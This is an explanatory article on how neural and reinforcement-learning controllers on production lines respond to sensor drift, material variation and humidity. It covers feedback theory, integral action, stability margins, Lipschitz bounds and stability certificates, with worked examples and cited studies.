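# How neural controllers on production lines respond to humidity, material fatigue and sensor drift

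## Learned controllers on a production line and the small changes that reach them

A learned controller is an automatic controller that chooses actions by a rule learned from data or a simulation. The rule is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that are tuned during training until its outputs suit the inputs. Learned controllers set valves in chemical plants, parameters on moulding machines and the motions of robots, and they are becoming common. For example, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a new version of CENTUM, a plant-wide control system made by the Japanese company Yokogawa, on sale from 19 November 2026 with "AI control" and "AI estimation" as standard functions.

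Conditions in a plant always vary a little. The air gets damper, a joint wears, or a temperature sensor starts to read slightly high. A micro-variation is a change like these in the surroundings, material, machine or sensors that is too small for an operator to notice. Engineers can work out on paper how a simple controller responds to one. A trained network's rule is learned rather than written by a person, so engineers have to analyse or test the network to find out how it responds.

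### The feedback loop and three kinds of controller

A steam coil heats a tank of water that the operator wants at 70 °C, the set point. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the set point and opens or closes the steam valve. The water warms or cools, and the sensor measures it again. This cycle is called a feedback loop, and it is useful because it can correct a disturbance without any information about the cause. Colder feed water, a draught across the tank and scale on the coil all lower the reading, and in each case the controller opens the valve further.

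The loop corrects only what the sensor measures, though, and many things that matter have no sensor. An injection moulding machine melts plastic granulate and presses it into a mould. Its loops control temperatures and pressures, but usually not the weight and dimensions of the finished part. *Online Prediction of Molded Part Quality in the Injection Molding Process* (Bogedale, Doerfel and colleagues, 2023) explains that measuring every part automatically costs too much for most factories. It adds that disturbances repeatedly shift part quality during production despite the machine's built-in controls.

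The commonest controller is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If e is the gap between set point and reading, the controller sets the valve to

u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt + K_d · de/dt

PID controllers dominate the lowest layer of plant automation, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). The proportional term responds to the present gap between the reading and the set point, the integral term to the gap accumulated over time, and the derivative term to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer or an automatic tuning routine picks a constant for each term. The integral term matters most for slow changes because it keeps growing as long as any gap remains, which drives the reading all the way back to the set point.

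A model predictive controller plans ahead using a mathematical model of the process. At each step it predicts the next stretch of operation, searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result within the permitted limits, carries out the first action, and then repeats the calculation with fresh readings. Its performance depends on how well the model matches the plant. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* that such controllers need regular maintenance to keep their performance. Refitting the model can take two weeks or more, and engineers typically have to disturb the process on purpose to do it.

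Reinforcement learning moves most of the computation to the time before the controller goes into service. An agent (here the controller) observes the state of the process, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns readings into actions, to raise the expected value of

R_t = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + …

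where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A designer who cares about yield might reward each kilogram of good product and subtract something for the steam. If the reward omits a quantity, training does nothing to protect it.

Much of this trial and error has to happen in a simulator or on past records, because extensive experiments cannot be run on a live plant. In their survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) note that the policy is optimal assuming the training environment is identical to the real one. The difference between the two is called model mismatch, and a micro-variation can add to it at any time. They also rated reinforcement learning's handling of constraints as immature, especially for limits on the process state. They found few implementations on physical equipment, mostly for PID tuning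 or small problems such as connected tanks.

### Where the network sits

A network can act directly on the plant. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an automated French news summary, describes an "AI control block" in the new CENTUM that runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops and computes commands from a trained model. The operator follows it on the usual screen, much as with a PID loop. (A 2022 trial of the method ran two valves of a butadiene distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan.) An error in a command reaches the valve at the next control step without anyone having to approve it. The network may correct the effect later if it appears in one of the network's input readings, but an effect that appears only in something unmeasured can last until somebody tests the product.

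Many of the methods in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* keep the PID controller and use learning to choose its constants, or build the PID formula into the policy network. When the network only chooses the constants, a modest mistake makes the loop sluggish or jumpy, but the integral term still brings the reading back to the set point as long as the loop stays stable.

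A network can also recommend set points to a person. The German chemical company Evonik describes one such system, COMPAS, in a November 2026 article. It is in use at Marl and Antwerp. Evonik's engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The models take in current process data, a dashboard shows the operators which way of running the plant looks most efficient, and the operators decide. An experienced operator will reject an absurd recommendation but can't tell one that is half a degree off from a good one. Human approval therefore catches large errors much better than small ones, and micro-variations mostly produce small ones. How much a small error matters depends on the back-off, the distance that the plant keeps from its limits. According to Evonik, the traditional safety margins use extra energy, which the models help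 to reduce.

In the remaining and least conspicuous position, the network estimates a quality that is hard to measure, and another controller uses the estimate. Process engineers call such an estimator a soft sensor. Chip makers use the term virtual metrology for estimating a product's measured quality from machine data. Lawrence and colleagues report that plants often sample a quality variable only once per eight-hour shift or once a day, whereas temperature, pressure and flow measurements arrive continuously. Engineers first run the soft sensor alongside the laboratory results. If it performs consistently, they use it as a measuring device in a control loop.

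The downstream controller acts on a soft sensor's estimate as if it were correct. Suppose the sensor overestimates a product's purity by 0.2 percentage points. The controller uses less steam and lets the purity fall until the estimate matches the set point. The true purity is then 0.2 points too low, although the display shows it on target. The next laboratory sample may reveal the gap, and engineers then commonly shift the estimates towards the laboratory values or retrain the model. Lawrence and colleagues consider soft sensors the most widely used application of machine learning in industry, although only 13 of the 534 publications in their count of methods reported use in a plant. They concede that many industrial applications may never be published.

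### How a small change gets in

A small change can affect a controller through a wrong sensor reading, a machine or material that responds differently, or a condition that nobody measures. These need different repairs, even when they cause the same fault in the product.

Sensor drift is a slow change in a sensor's error while the measured quantity stays the same. A thermocouple, for example, measures temperature from the voltage between two wires of different alloys joined at the hot end. Heat gradually degrades the wires, which makes drift hard to avoid. *Simulating Error Due to Acquired Thermoelectric Inhomogeneity* treats the resulting error as depending mainly on the thermocouple's past operating temperature, how long it operated at that temperature, and the temperature at the time of measurement.

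Sensor drift varies widely in size. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Cold-Working Deformation on the Measurement Accuracy and Stability*, kept nuclear-grade thermocouples of the common type K at 350 °C for 720 hours. The output drifted by 8 to 16 microvolts, or about 0.2 to 0.4 °C, and wires deformed more heavily during manufacture drifted more. They also cite a harsher case, in which thermocouples read about 10 to 50 °C too low after 1,500 hours at 1,100 to 1,150 °C in a gas-cooled reactor. Only the smaller drift is a micro-variation. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, describe a related problem in robots called "long-horizon drift", in which sensor calibration, clock synchronisation and the robot's estimate of its own state gradually deteriorate over a long deployment.

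Process drift is a slow change in how the machine or the material responds to the same action. Fatigue and wear both cause it. As the gears in a robot's joint wear, the same motor command leaves the gripper in a slightly different place, even if every sensor is accurate. Nylon changes as it absorbs water from the air. Bogedale and colleagues tested this, among other disturbances, on a moulding machine by setting the moisture of the granulate at six levels between 0.05 and 0.18%. Part quality varied widely over those trials, but the mould temperature also changed, so the variation can't all be attributed to moisture. Recycled plastic also varies from batch to batch. *Investigating the Impact of Seasonal Input Stream Fluctuations on Post-Consumer High-Density Polyethylene* reports that a thicker melt needs more pressure to fill the mould and produces lighter parts. The largest difference in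 part weight between batches was 13 milligrams, which is marginal for most purposes but can matter where a validated process has a narrow tolerance.

Controllers often have no sensor for humidity or ambient temperature, but the effects of both can be visible even when nobody adjusts the line. In *Online high-precision prediction method for injection molding product weight*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 400 consecutive mouldings of a polypropylene part at constant settings, with no manual intervention and a mould temperature controller accurate to 0.1 °C. The part's weight still fluctuated. They attribute this to the condition of the machine, the raw material and the surroundings, but don't separate the three effects, so the experiment doesn't show how much the air alone contributed.

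They also argue that the surroundings act mostly indirectly, through the machine or the material. Damp air, for instance, wets nylon granulate, which then flows differently. This makes it hard to separate an unmeasured condition from process drift, but in practice the distinction matters less than whether any signal available to the controller reflects the change. Li and colleagues expect that, with enough sensors on the machine and in the mould, engineers will be able to identify the causes of most weight fluctuations.

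### Why operators miss what a network may react to

Whether a person watching a screen can perceive a change depends on its speed as well as its size. A thermocouple that drifts by 0.3 °C in thirty days moves by 0.01 °C a day, which is imperceptible over a single shift.

Ordinary scatter also hides many small changes. *Speed of sound for understanding metals in extreme environments* gives the standard tolerance of a type K thermocouple as ±2.2 K or ±0.75%, whichever is greater. Two new thermocouples in the same bath could therefore disagree by four degrees without either being defective, so an operator can learn nothing from a difference of a few tenths. Moulded parts are no easier to judge by eye. For one of their products, a plastic housing, Bogedale and colleagues deliberately varied temperatures and injection flow and inserted pauses over four days. Even so, the standard deviation across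 1,167 parts works out at about 0.02 mm on an inner diameter of 85 mm, and about 0.05 g on a weight of 59 g.

The feedback loop also hides sensor drift and scale buildup from an operator who watches only temperatures. If the sensor in the heated tank reads 0.3 °C high, the integral term lowers the steam flow until the display shows 70.0 °C again, which leaves the water at 69.7 °C. If scale builds up on the coil, the water does stay at 70 °C, and the only trace is a valve that is somewhat further open than it was in spring.

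None of this protects a network, because the network takes in the numbers and not the impression they make on a person. For a small change in its inputs x₁ to xₙ, the change in its action is approximately

Δu ≈ g₁ · Δx₁ + g₂ · Δx₂ + … + gₙ · Δxₙ

where each g is a local gain: how much the action changes for a small change in that input, near the present operating point. A PID controller that reads one temperature has gains that someone chose and can look up. A network may have dozens of inputs, and its local gains came out of training and differ from one operating point to the next. Small shifts in several inputs can cancel, or they can add up to a noticeable action while every single reading looks normal.

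The relations between signals matter even more than the signals. Imagine two thermometers on a distillation column whose readings have always differed by 5.0 °C, give or take 0.1, while both wandered over several degrees as production went up and down. The difference between two temperatures says a lot about what is in the column, so training may well give it a large weight. Now one thermometer drifts by 0.3 °C. Its reading is still well inside the range that everyone is used to, but the difference has moved by three times its usual variation. Either the network's output shifts as if the composition had changed, or the input now lies in a region where training provided no examples and the output is anybody's guess. (A network that gave the difference little weight would hardly respond at all. The size of the response depends on the particular network, and a data sheet for the thermometer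 cannot supply it.)

There is some direct evidence that digits a person would ignore contain useful information. Li and colleagues trained their weight-predicting network once on precise data from the machine's controller and once on the rounded values that such machines export. The typical prediction error was 23.8% larger with the rounded values, which shows that the network used very small differences in the data. The result does not measure the harm from a drifting sensor, because they retrained the network for each kind of data.

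Training data also reflect the conditions at the time they were collected. A soft sensor fitted to one operating mode loses accuracy as the process moves away from it, and fewer than a third of the soft sensors in the survey by Lawrence and colleagues update themselves with new samples. One remedy is to train on a wider range of conditions, so Bogedale and colleagues deliberately varied moisture, temperatures and pauses. This is mainly useful for the disturbances included in training. Li and colleagues instead kept the period short, training on the first 100 mouldings and testing on the next 100, because drift in conditions over a longer run might have made the predictions very inaccurate, even with the machine settings unchanged.

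## Theory of how a feedback loop passes on or amplifies a small change

A feedback loop protects the product against disturbances much better than against errors in its own sensor, and a little algebra shows why. In the heated tank, let y be the water's deviation from the set point in degrees, u the change in steam flow from its usual value, and m the sensor's reading of y. Then

y = g · u + d

m = y + b

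u = −k · m

The process gain g is the number of degrees the water warms per unit of extra steam. The controller gain k is the amount of steam the controller takes away per degree of reading. The disturbance d is the temperature change that a draught, say, would cause if the valve stayed put, and b is the sensor's error. Inserting the reading and the action into the first line gives

y = (d − g · k · b) / (1 + g · k)

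Suppose g · k = 4. A draught that would have cooled the water by 1 °C now cools it by 0.2 °C, or 20% as much. A sensor that reads 1 °C too high leaves the water 0.8 °C too cold, which is 80% of the sensor error. A higher gain lowers the first percentage and raises the second by the same amount.

Control engineers call 1/(1 + g·k) the sensitivity function, S, and g·k/(1 + g·k) the complementary sensitivity function, T. Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, counts S + T = 1 among the fundamental limitations of control design because it means S and T can't both be small. Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, similarly explains that keeping sensor noise out of the product requires a small loop gain, while another design goal requires a large one.

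Even a more sophisticated controller cannot distinguish a real disturbance, d, from a sensor error, b, using one reading alone. The reading equals g·u + (d + b), so knowing the control action u reveals at most the sum d + b. A draught that cools the water by 0.3 °C and a sensor that reads 0.3 °C low produce the same readings, although only the draught requires more steam. More training does not help a neural network tell them apart. It needs other information, such as a second sensor, a laboratory sample or a difference in speed between the disturbance and the sensor error.

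Speed helps distinguish ordinary measurement noise from real changes in the process. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend a small loop gain at the frequencies where the noise is concentrated, which are typically high. A tank can't change temperature ten times a second, so a controller loses little by ignoring fluctuations that fast. Speed doesn't help distinguish sensor drift from the build-up of scale on the coil, because both take weeks.

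Feedback largely offsets process drift that changes g. If the operator raises the set point by 1 °C, this controller raises the water temperature by g·k/(1 + g·k), or 0.80 °C. If wear then reduces g by 10%, the same increase in set point raises the water temperature by 0.78 °C, about 2% less.

### The offset that a policy without integral action leaves

Integral action changes the two shares to 0% and 100%. In its simplest form the controller adjusts the steam a little at every step:

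u(t+1) = u(t) − k_i · m(t)

The steam flow stops changing only when the reading m is zero, so y = −b. This steady value doesn't depend on the disturbance, but it includes the full sensor error. With the thermometer that reads 0.3 °C high, the water ends up 0.3 °C too cold, compared with 0.24 °C under the proportional controller.

Many learned policies have no integral term. They compute the action from the present readings alone, and a policy like that can produce a lasting extra action only if the readings stay different. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot driving up a slope under proportional control. The motor needs a constant extra force against gravity, the controller supplies force only in proportion to the speed error, and so the robot settles at a speed below its target. (Integral action has a weakness too. Once a valve is fully open, the accumulated error keeps growing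 without any effect, and the controller has to work it off later.)

A learned policy may show no offset when the plant accepts the controller, because training can build the right steady action for the simulator's conditions into the network as a constant. If the real disturbance later differs from the simulated one by δ, the offset becomes δ/(1 + g·k). The water then moves slowly away from 70 °C as scale builds up, although neither the network nor the sensor has changed.

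A network with memory can still lack true integral action, as Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) prove for the LSTM, a common type, in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*. An LSTM passes only values between −1 and 1 to its output layer, so its action can't exceed a fixed number set by the output weights. Under a constant error, an integral term grows without limit, so no LSTM can reproduce it for all times. The theorem has modest practical importance, because real valves also have limits and an LSTM can learn to integrate over the time spans used in training. But those spans may be much shorter than the weeks over which a plant drifts.

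A "leaky" integral, in which old errors gradually lose weight, has a related defect: it never removes a disturbance completely. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) works through this case for a scalar loop. The paper is about steering language models, but the algebra is the same. Once the loop settles, the leaky integral equals the present error, so it acts like extra proportional gain. If it adds another 4 to the tank's g·k of 4, the share of a disturbance that gets through falls from 20% to 11%.

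The obvious remedy is to keep an exact integral and let the network add to it. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues show that a PID controller is a small recurrent network with three adjustable weights and a fixed memory of two numbers (the running sum of errors and the last error). When they started from a heavily tuned PID controller and trained it together with an added network, the loss on simulated test plants fell by 1.9 to 3.5%. When they started from generic PID gains, they missed their target of a 5% improvement in all three families of plants. Most of the performance in these tests therefore came from a well-tuned PID controller.

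A fusion study measures the effect of the missing integral more directly. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. In the Chinese company ENN's EXL-50U tokamak, the plasma tends to slip up or down, and a controller pushes it back by setting the voltage on a coil. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network that read only the plasma's present vertical displacement and was rewarded at each step by the amount that displacement fell. They trained it on a simulation reconstructed from one plasma discharge and tested it on a simulation of another, so the test included some model mismatch.

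In the test, the target position rose by 50 mm, stayed there and returned, all within 250 milliseconds. The tracking index was the integral of t·|e| over time, where e is the error, so late errors count more than early ones. The third column below gives the constant error that would produce the same index.

| Controller | Tracking index (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Equivalent constant error | Typical coil voltage (root mean square) |
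|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 2.1 mm | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 30.7 mm | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral | 9.20 | 2.9 mm | 36.8 V |
| Learned policy | 14.14 | 4.5 mm | 24.4 V |
| Learned policy with integral | 3.06 | 1.0 mm | 30.3 V |

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a classical controller with fixed gains calculated from a simplified model. Without an integral, it held the plasma far from the target and never settled. The learned policy without an integral did much better than LQR but worse than PID, and adding the integral made the learned policy the best of all. The index also counts errors on the way up and down, so the improvement can't all come from removing a steady offset.

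Xing and colleagues ran the policy on the real device, without retuning it, in more than ten discharges. In seven of these they compared it with the PID controller that had been running just before. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the learned policy used less voltage every time. But in one discharge the policy was still in control when the plasma current began to fall, and the plasma drifted away from its target and oscillated more and more. Xing and colleagues expect that better control in this phase will need a more robust or adaptive controller, beyond the integral they added. The falling current was a far bigger change than a micro-variation, and no other controller went through the same phase for comparison. Still, an integral can't be expected to fix this kind of failure, because the plasma had begun to respond differently to the coil.

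### When a small change tips a loop over

A loop in which every action takes a step to have its effect can become unstable. Suppose that

y(t+1) = a · y(t) + g · u(t), with u(t) = −k · y(t)

where a is the share of a deviation that would still be there one step later without control. Together these give y(t+1) = (a − g·k) · y(t). Each step multiplies the deviation by a − g·k, so it dies out if the size of that number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

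If a = 0.9 and g = 1, a controller with k = 0.9 has a multiplier of 0 and removes a deviation in a single step. With k = 1.8 the multiplier is −0.9, so the controller overshoots every time, and the deviation changes sign and shrinks by 10% per step. The table shows what happens when wear or a new batch of material raises g by a few per cent. It also shows the standard deviation of y when a random shock with a standard deviation of 1 hits the process at every step, which is 1/√(1 − (a − g·k)²).

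| Rise in g | Multiplier, k = 0.9 | Scatter of y, k = 0.9 | Multiplier, k = 1.8 | Scatter of y, k = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 | −0.900 | 2.3 |
| 3% | −0.027 | 1.0 | −0.954 | 3.3 |
| 5% | −0.045 | 1.0 | −0.990 | 7.1 |
| 6% | −0.054 | 1.0 | −1.008 | grows without limit |

A 6% rise in g is harmless at the lower gain but destabilises the loop at the higher one, where the threshold is a rise of 5.6%. With the 6% rise, the deviation grows slowly, by 0.8% per step, and takes about 87 steps to double. The scatter increases well before g reaches the threshold, while the average stays on target.

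A designer might still choose k = 1.8 because it handles lasting disturbances better. If the disturbance adds d at every step, y settles at d/(1 − a + g·k), which is 10·d without control, d with k = 0.9 and 0.53·d with k = 1.8. Training that rewards small offsets, in a simulator with few random shocks and g always exactly 1, could well arrive at the higher gain, and the simulator would never reveal that gain's drawbacks.

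Model mismatch is not always harmful. Malikopoulos (2026), in *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, derives conditions under which the best control for an inaccurate model is also the best control for the real plant. The model can predict the wrong trajectory as long as its errors don't change which action is best. The conditions are demanding and include full observation of the plant's state, but the principle also holds for the small loop, where a 6% error in g hardly matters when k = 0.9.

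### From one gain to the local gains of a network

A network's Jacobian at an operating point is the table of its local gains, one for each pair of input and action. For small deviations, the network behaves like a linear controller with these gains, so the test above applies with the local gain in place of k. With several states, a − g·k becomes a matrix, and the loop is locally stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1.

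Because the local gains vary with the operating point, the same network can act like the controller with k = 0.9 at one production rate and like the one with k = 1.8 at a higher rate. A 6% change in the process would then be harmless at the lower rate but cause oscillations at the higher one. An engineer who tests the network at a single operating point therefore learns little about how it behaves at others.

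A ReLU unit, the most common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Even a very small network of these units, reading a single number and outputting zero when that number is zero, can have one gain above the target and a different one below it. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) defines the stability margin of such a loop as 1 minus the size of the multiplier on the side where it is larger. A positive margin guarantees stability, but a loop can also be stable without one. Suppose k is 1.8 above the target and 0.9 below it, and g rises by 6%. A deviation above the target then becomes a deviation below it that is 0.8% larger, and the next step removes about 95% of that.

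Larger networks can be much more sensitive. Young and Pugeault (2026) report in *GIFT* that policies from deep reinforcement learning often produce chaotic motion, in which tiny initial changes significantly alter long-term behaviour. Further training with a reward for stability made the motion less chaotic, with comparable task performance. Their tasks involved contact forces, such as those when a robot's foot hits the ground, which are far more abrupt than anything in a heated tank, so the result is more relevant to robots on a production line than to valves.

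A network with several inputs can also amplify the drift of a single sensor. If warm air in the hall raises the reading m₁ of one thermometer in the tank by 1 unit and the reading m₂ of another by 1.5, the combination 3·m₁ − 2·m₂ cancels the effect of the air exactly and still follows the water temperature one for one. The network would probably learn this combination in training because it is more accurate on all the data. But if the controller then holds the combination at the set point with integral action, a drift of 0.3 °C in the first thermometer puts the water off by 0.9 °C, because the weight of 3 that helps cancel the effect of the air also triples the drift.

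### Limits on how fast a network's output can change

Nobody can check the Jacobian at every operating point, so researchers look for one number that covers them all. The Lipschitz constant L of a network f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It equals the largest size that the Jacobian reaches anywhere, as *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) notes. If L is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree, a sensor drift of 0.3 °C can't directly move the valve by more than 1.5 points.

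Computing L exactly is hard for a large network, but an upper bound is easy. A network alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function, such as ReLU, that never changes faster than its input. The norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, derives this product bound from the rule for functions applied one after another.

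The product bound can be far too high, partly because successive layers may stretch most in different directions. If the first layer multiplies one signal by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse, each layer has a norm of 10 and the bound is 100, although the true constant is at most 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason, that the bound does not use the fact that a ReLU unit's slope is never negative. For example, if one ReLU unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The bound is 2 because it must also hold for units that output the absolute value of their input, which would give 2·|x| with the same weights.

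A designer can also limit L during training. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) does this for policies that imitate recorded behaviour and derives guarantees against observation errors of limited size. The drawback, by the first formula, is that a low gain lets more of each disturbance through. A process that is unstable by itself also needs a minimum gain, so a policy that is too flat can't stabilize it. For example, if a = 1.1, deviations grow by 10% per step without control, and g·k has to lie between 0.1 and 2.1.

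The controller's Lipschitz constant, L, also limits only the immediate change in the action. On each pass around the loop, the changed action alters the process, which alters the next reading and so the next action. The loop with k = 1.8 and g = 1.06 is unstable even though L is a modest 1.8.

### Less sensitivity at one frequency means more at another

In 1945 or thereabouts the engineer Hendrik Bode found that a loop can't suppress disturbances at every frequency. For a process that is stable without control, and a loop gain that fades quickly enough at high frequencies, his result is

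∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

taken over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. S is again the share of a disturbance that gets through. Where the loop suppresses disturbances, S is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, so there must be other frequencies at which S is above 1 and the loop makes disturbances worse. For an unstable process the integral is positive and the balance is less favourable still. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface elsewhere.

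The same kind of balance holds for the loop with a = 0.9. Compared with no control, a gain of k = 0.9 cuts the effect of a constant disturbance to 10%, but makes the effect of a disturbance that changes sign at every step 1.9 times as large. With k = 1.8, the effect of the constant disturbance falls to 5% of its uncontrolled size, and that of the alternating one rises to 19 times. Doubling the gain therefore roughly halves the remaining effect of slow disturbances and makes the effect of the fastest ones ten times as large.

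*Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) compared controllers for the swirling flow behind an obstacle, using designs based on models of increasing detail. The more detailed models led to controllers that also acted to suppress faster motions, which amplified disturbances over a broad range of other frequencies and made the controllers increasingly unstable. The final design used a simpler model that captured 77% of the flow's energy.

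Bode's theorem applies to linear systems whose properties don't change with time. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) traces the limits for such systems to properties of the process and the loop, whatever method produced the controller. A neural policy isn't linear, so the exact formula may not hold for large movements. But for small deviations around a fixed operating point, such as micro-variations, the network acts like its Jacobian, and the theorem therefore applies. If training makes a policy unusually good at cancelling slow changes in humidity, the policy is also worth testing on disturbances that last only a few minutes.

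### What a stability certificate proves

A Lyapunov function makes it possible to prove that a loop is stable without simulating every possible course of events. It assigns a number V to each state of the process. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every path the controlled process can take. The state then converges to the target. For the scalar loop, V = y² works because each step multiplies it by (a − g·k)². With k = 1.8 and g = 1, this factor is 0.81, which proves stability. After g rises by 6%, the factor is 1.016, so V grows at each step and the proof, which holds for g = 1, no longer applies to the plant.

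For a neural controller, people now usually train a second network to serve as V and then check it by computer. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, build V from ReLU units, which divide the space of states into regions where V is linear. The program checks each region, and if it finds a state that violates a condition, it adds that state to the training data and tries again. This took 11 seconds for a pendulum with a neural controller and about 53 minutes for a two-joint robot arm. The competing programs ran out of time or failed on the arm.

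The certificate for the arm covers joint angles within 22.5° of the target and assumes that the masses and lengths of the links are known exactly. A worn joint would fall outside these assumptions. The arm has four state variables (two angles and two speeds), while a plant controller may read dozens of signals. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a Lyapunov function of this type is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Such certification is therefore realistic at present only for a single machine or a small loop.

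Other certificates rest on similar assumptions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a test problem on the stability of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. To simplify verification, the benchmark (2026) replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so a successful proof is about the approximation. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) obtains a certificate, again valid within a limited region, for a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet.

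Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, point out that several earlier studies assumed exact dynamics. Their own method allows for an unknown disturbance whose size never exceeds a known limit. Because of this disturbance, they can prove only that the state comes within a certain distance of the target and stays there. In the scalar loop, with disturbances of size up to ε, that distance is ε/(1 − |a − g·k|), which is ε for k = 0.9 and 10·ε for k = 1.8. A plant would need at least that much back-off.

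The disturbance limit in these proofs may depend on the state, so in principle it can also cover process drift. A possible 6% error in g amounts to a disturbance of up to 0.06·k·|y|. The worst-case multiplier is 0.054 with k = 0.9, so the proof works, but 1.008 with k = 1.8, where the proof correctly fails. Sensor errors need an extra step because the controller in these proofs reads the true state. An engineer could use the controller's Lipschitz constant L to treat a sensor error b as an error of up to L·|b| in the action.

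Even a robust certificate does not show that the sensor is accurate, because a loop with a drifted thermometer can be stable around the wrong temperature.

A reachable set contains all the states the process can get to within a given time. The calculation starts from a set of possible initial states and a set of possible disturbances and works forward step by step. If the scalar loop starts within a distance r of the target, it is within |a − g·k|·r + ε after one step. The engineer then checks that the reachable set stays inside the permitted limits. The result depends on the chosen set of disturbances. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, choose it so that all measured trajectories lie inside the resulting reachable set. This is a sensible rule, but if all the measurements come from a dry spring, the reachable set is not guaranteed to contain the trajectories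 that occur in a damp August.

Schulte and colleagues use these sets to test whether the remaining uncertainty matters. They simulate a model predictive controller that ignores the disturbances and another that knows them in advance, then compare their control costs. If the two perform about equally, a better model would help little. A plant could run the same comparison with its expected drift as the disturbance, which would show how much that drift could worsen control before anyone trains a network.

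Designers can also build stability in from the start. *React to Surprises* (2025) describes a family of neural policies that all keep the loop stable, whatever the reward or training data, provided the assumptions about the process hold. Designers can also put a safety layer around an ordinary policy. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, predict a critical quantity one step ahead and switch to a classical backup controller if the prediction exceeds a threshold. In simulations, performance declined gradually when they changed the masses by up to 30%, with the backup taking over where the policy fell short. Their certificate did not extend to a drone with 12 state variables, yet the policy flew it without triggering the backup, so a loop without a proof of stability is not necessarily unstable. A safety layer of this kind guards against large excursions,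 but it would not correct a product that is slightly off target for months, because the error would never reach the threshold.

### Worst-case errors and natural drift

Much of the research on errors in a policy's inputs assumes an adversary who picks the most harmful error at each step. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) cites a proof that a policy's smoothness, meaning how little its actions change when its inputs change slightly, limits the loss in performance. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), adversarial errors generally disrupted policies for mobile data collectors more than random errors within the same limits did. A policy trained to be smooth did slightly worse than the ordinary policy when the inputs had no errors and slightly better when they did.

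Natural drift, which is neither adversarial nor random in this sense, is slow, so today's error is almost the same as yesterday's. How much harm this does depends on the loop. The table shows how a sensor error of size 1 affects y under the integral controller with a cautious g·k_i = 0.1 and under the aggressive proportional controller with k = 1.8.

| Sensor error | Cautious integral loop | Aggressive loop, k = 1.8 |
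|---|---|---|
| Constant, as in slow drift | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Random at each step (standard deviations) | 0.23 | 4.1 |
| Worst case chosen by an adversary | 1.0 | 18 |

In the cautious loop, random errors largely average out but a constant error passes through in full, so slow drift does as much harm as the worst error an adversary could choose. A test with random noise would understate that harm by a factor of about four. In the aggressive loop, an adversary drives the overshoot by flipping the sign of the error at every step, and this worst case is about 19 times as bad as drift. Designing for it would sacrifice a lot of performance to guard against something a thermocouple doesn't do. Neither random-noise tests nor adversarial tests can therefore replace a test with a slow, steady error.

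In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute how far the behaviour of a finished policy's sensors can depart from the assumed model before the expected reward falls below a chosen threshold. Calibration drift is one of the motives for the work. In the "sticky" version the departure stays the same over time, and in the "non-sticky" version it can change at every step in response to what has happened so far. The sticky version is closer to drift, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, compared with polynomial growth for the non-sticky one. A plant can safely use the non-sticky calculation, since a policy that tolerates changing errors of a given size also tolerates constant ones, though the resulting tolerance may be stricter than necessary.

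Natural changes tend to affect several inputs at once. A damp day, for example, can alter the material, the air and more than one sensor. Suppose a network has 25 inputs, each with a local gain of 1 and an error of 0.1. The action typically changes by about 0.5 if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but by 2.5 if they all have the same sign. If the local gains had mixed signs, a shared error could cancel almost completely. Engineers therefore have to test the combinations of changes that actually occur together in their plant.

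## Calculations and simulations of what predictability costs in yield

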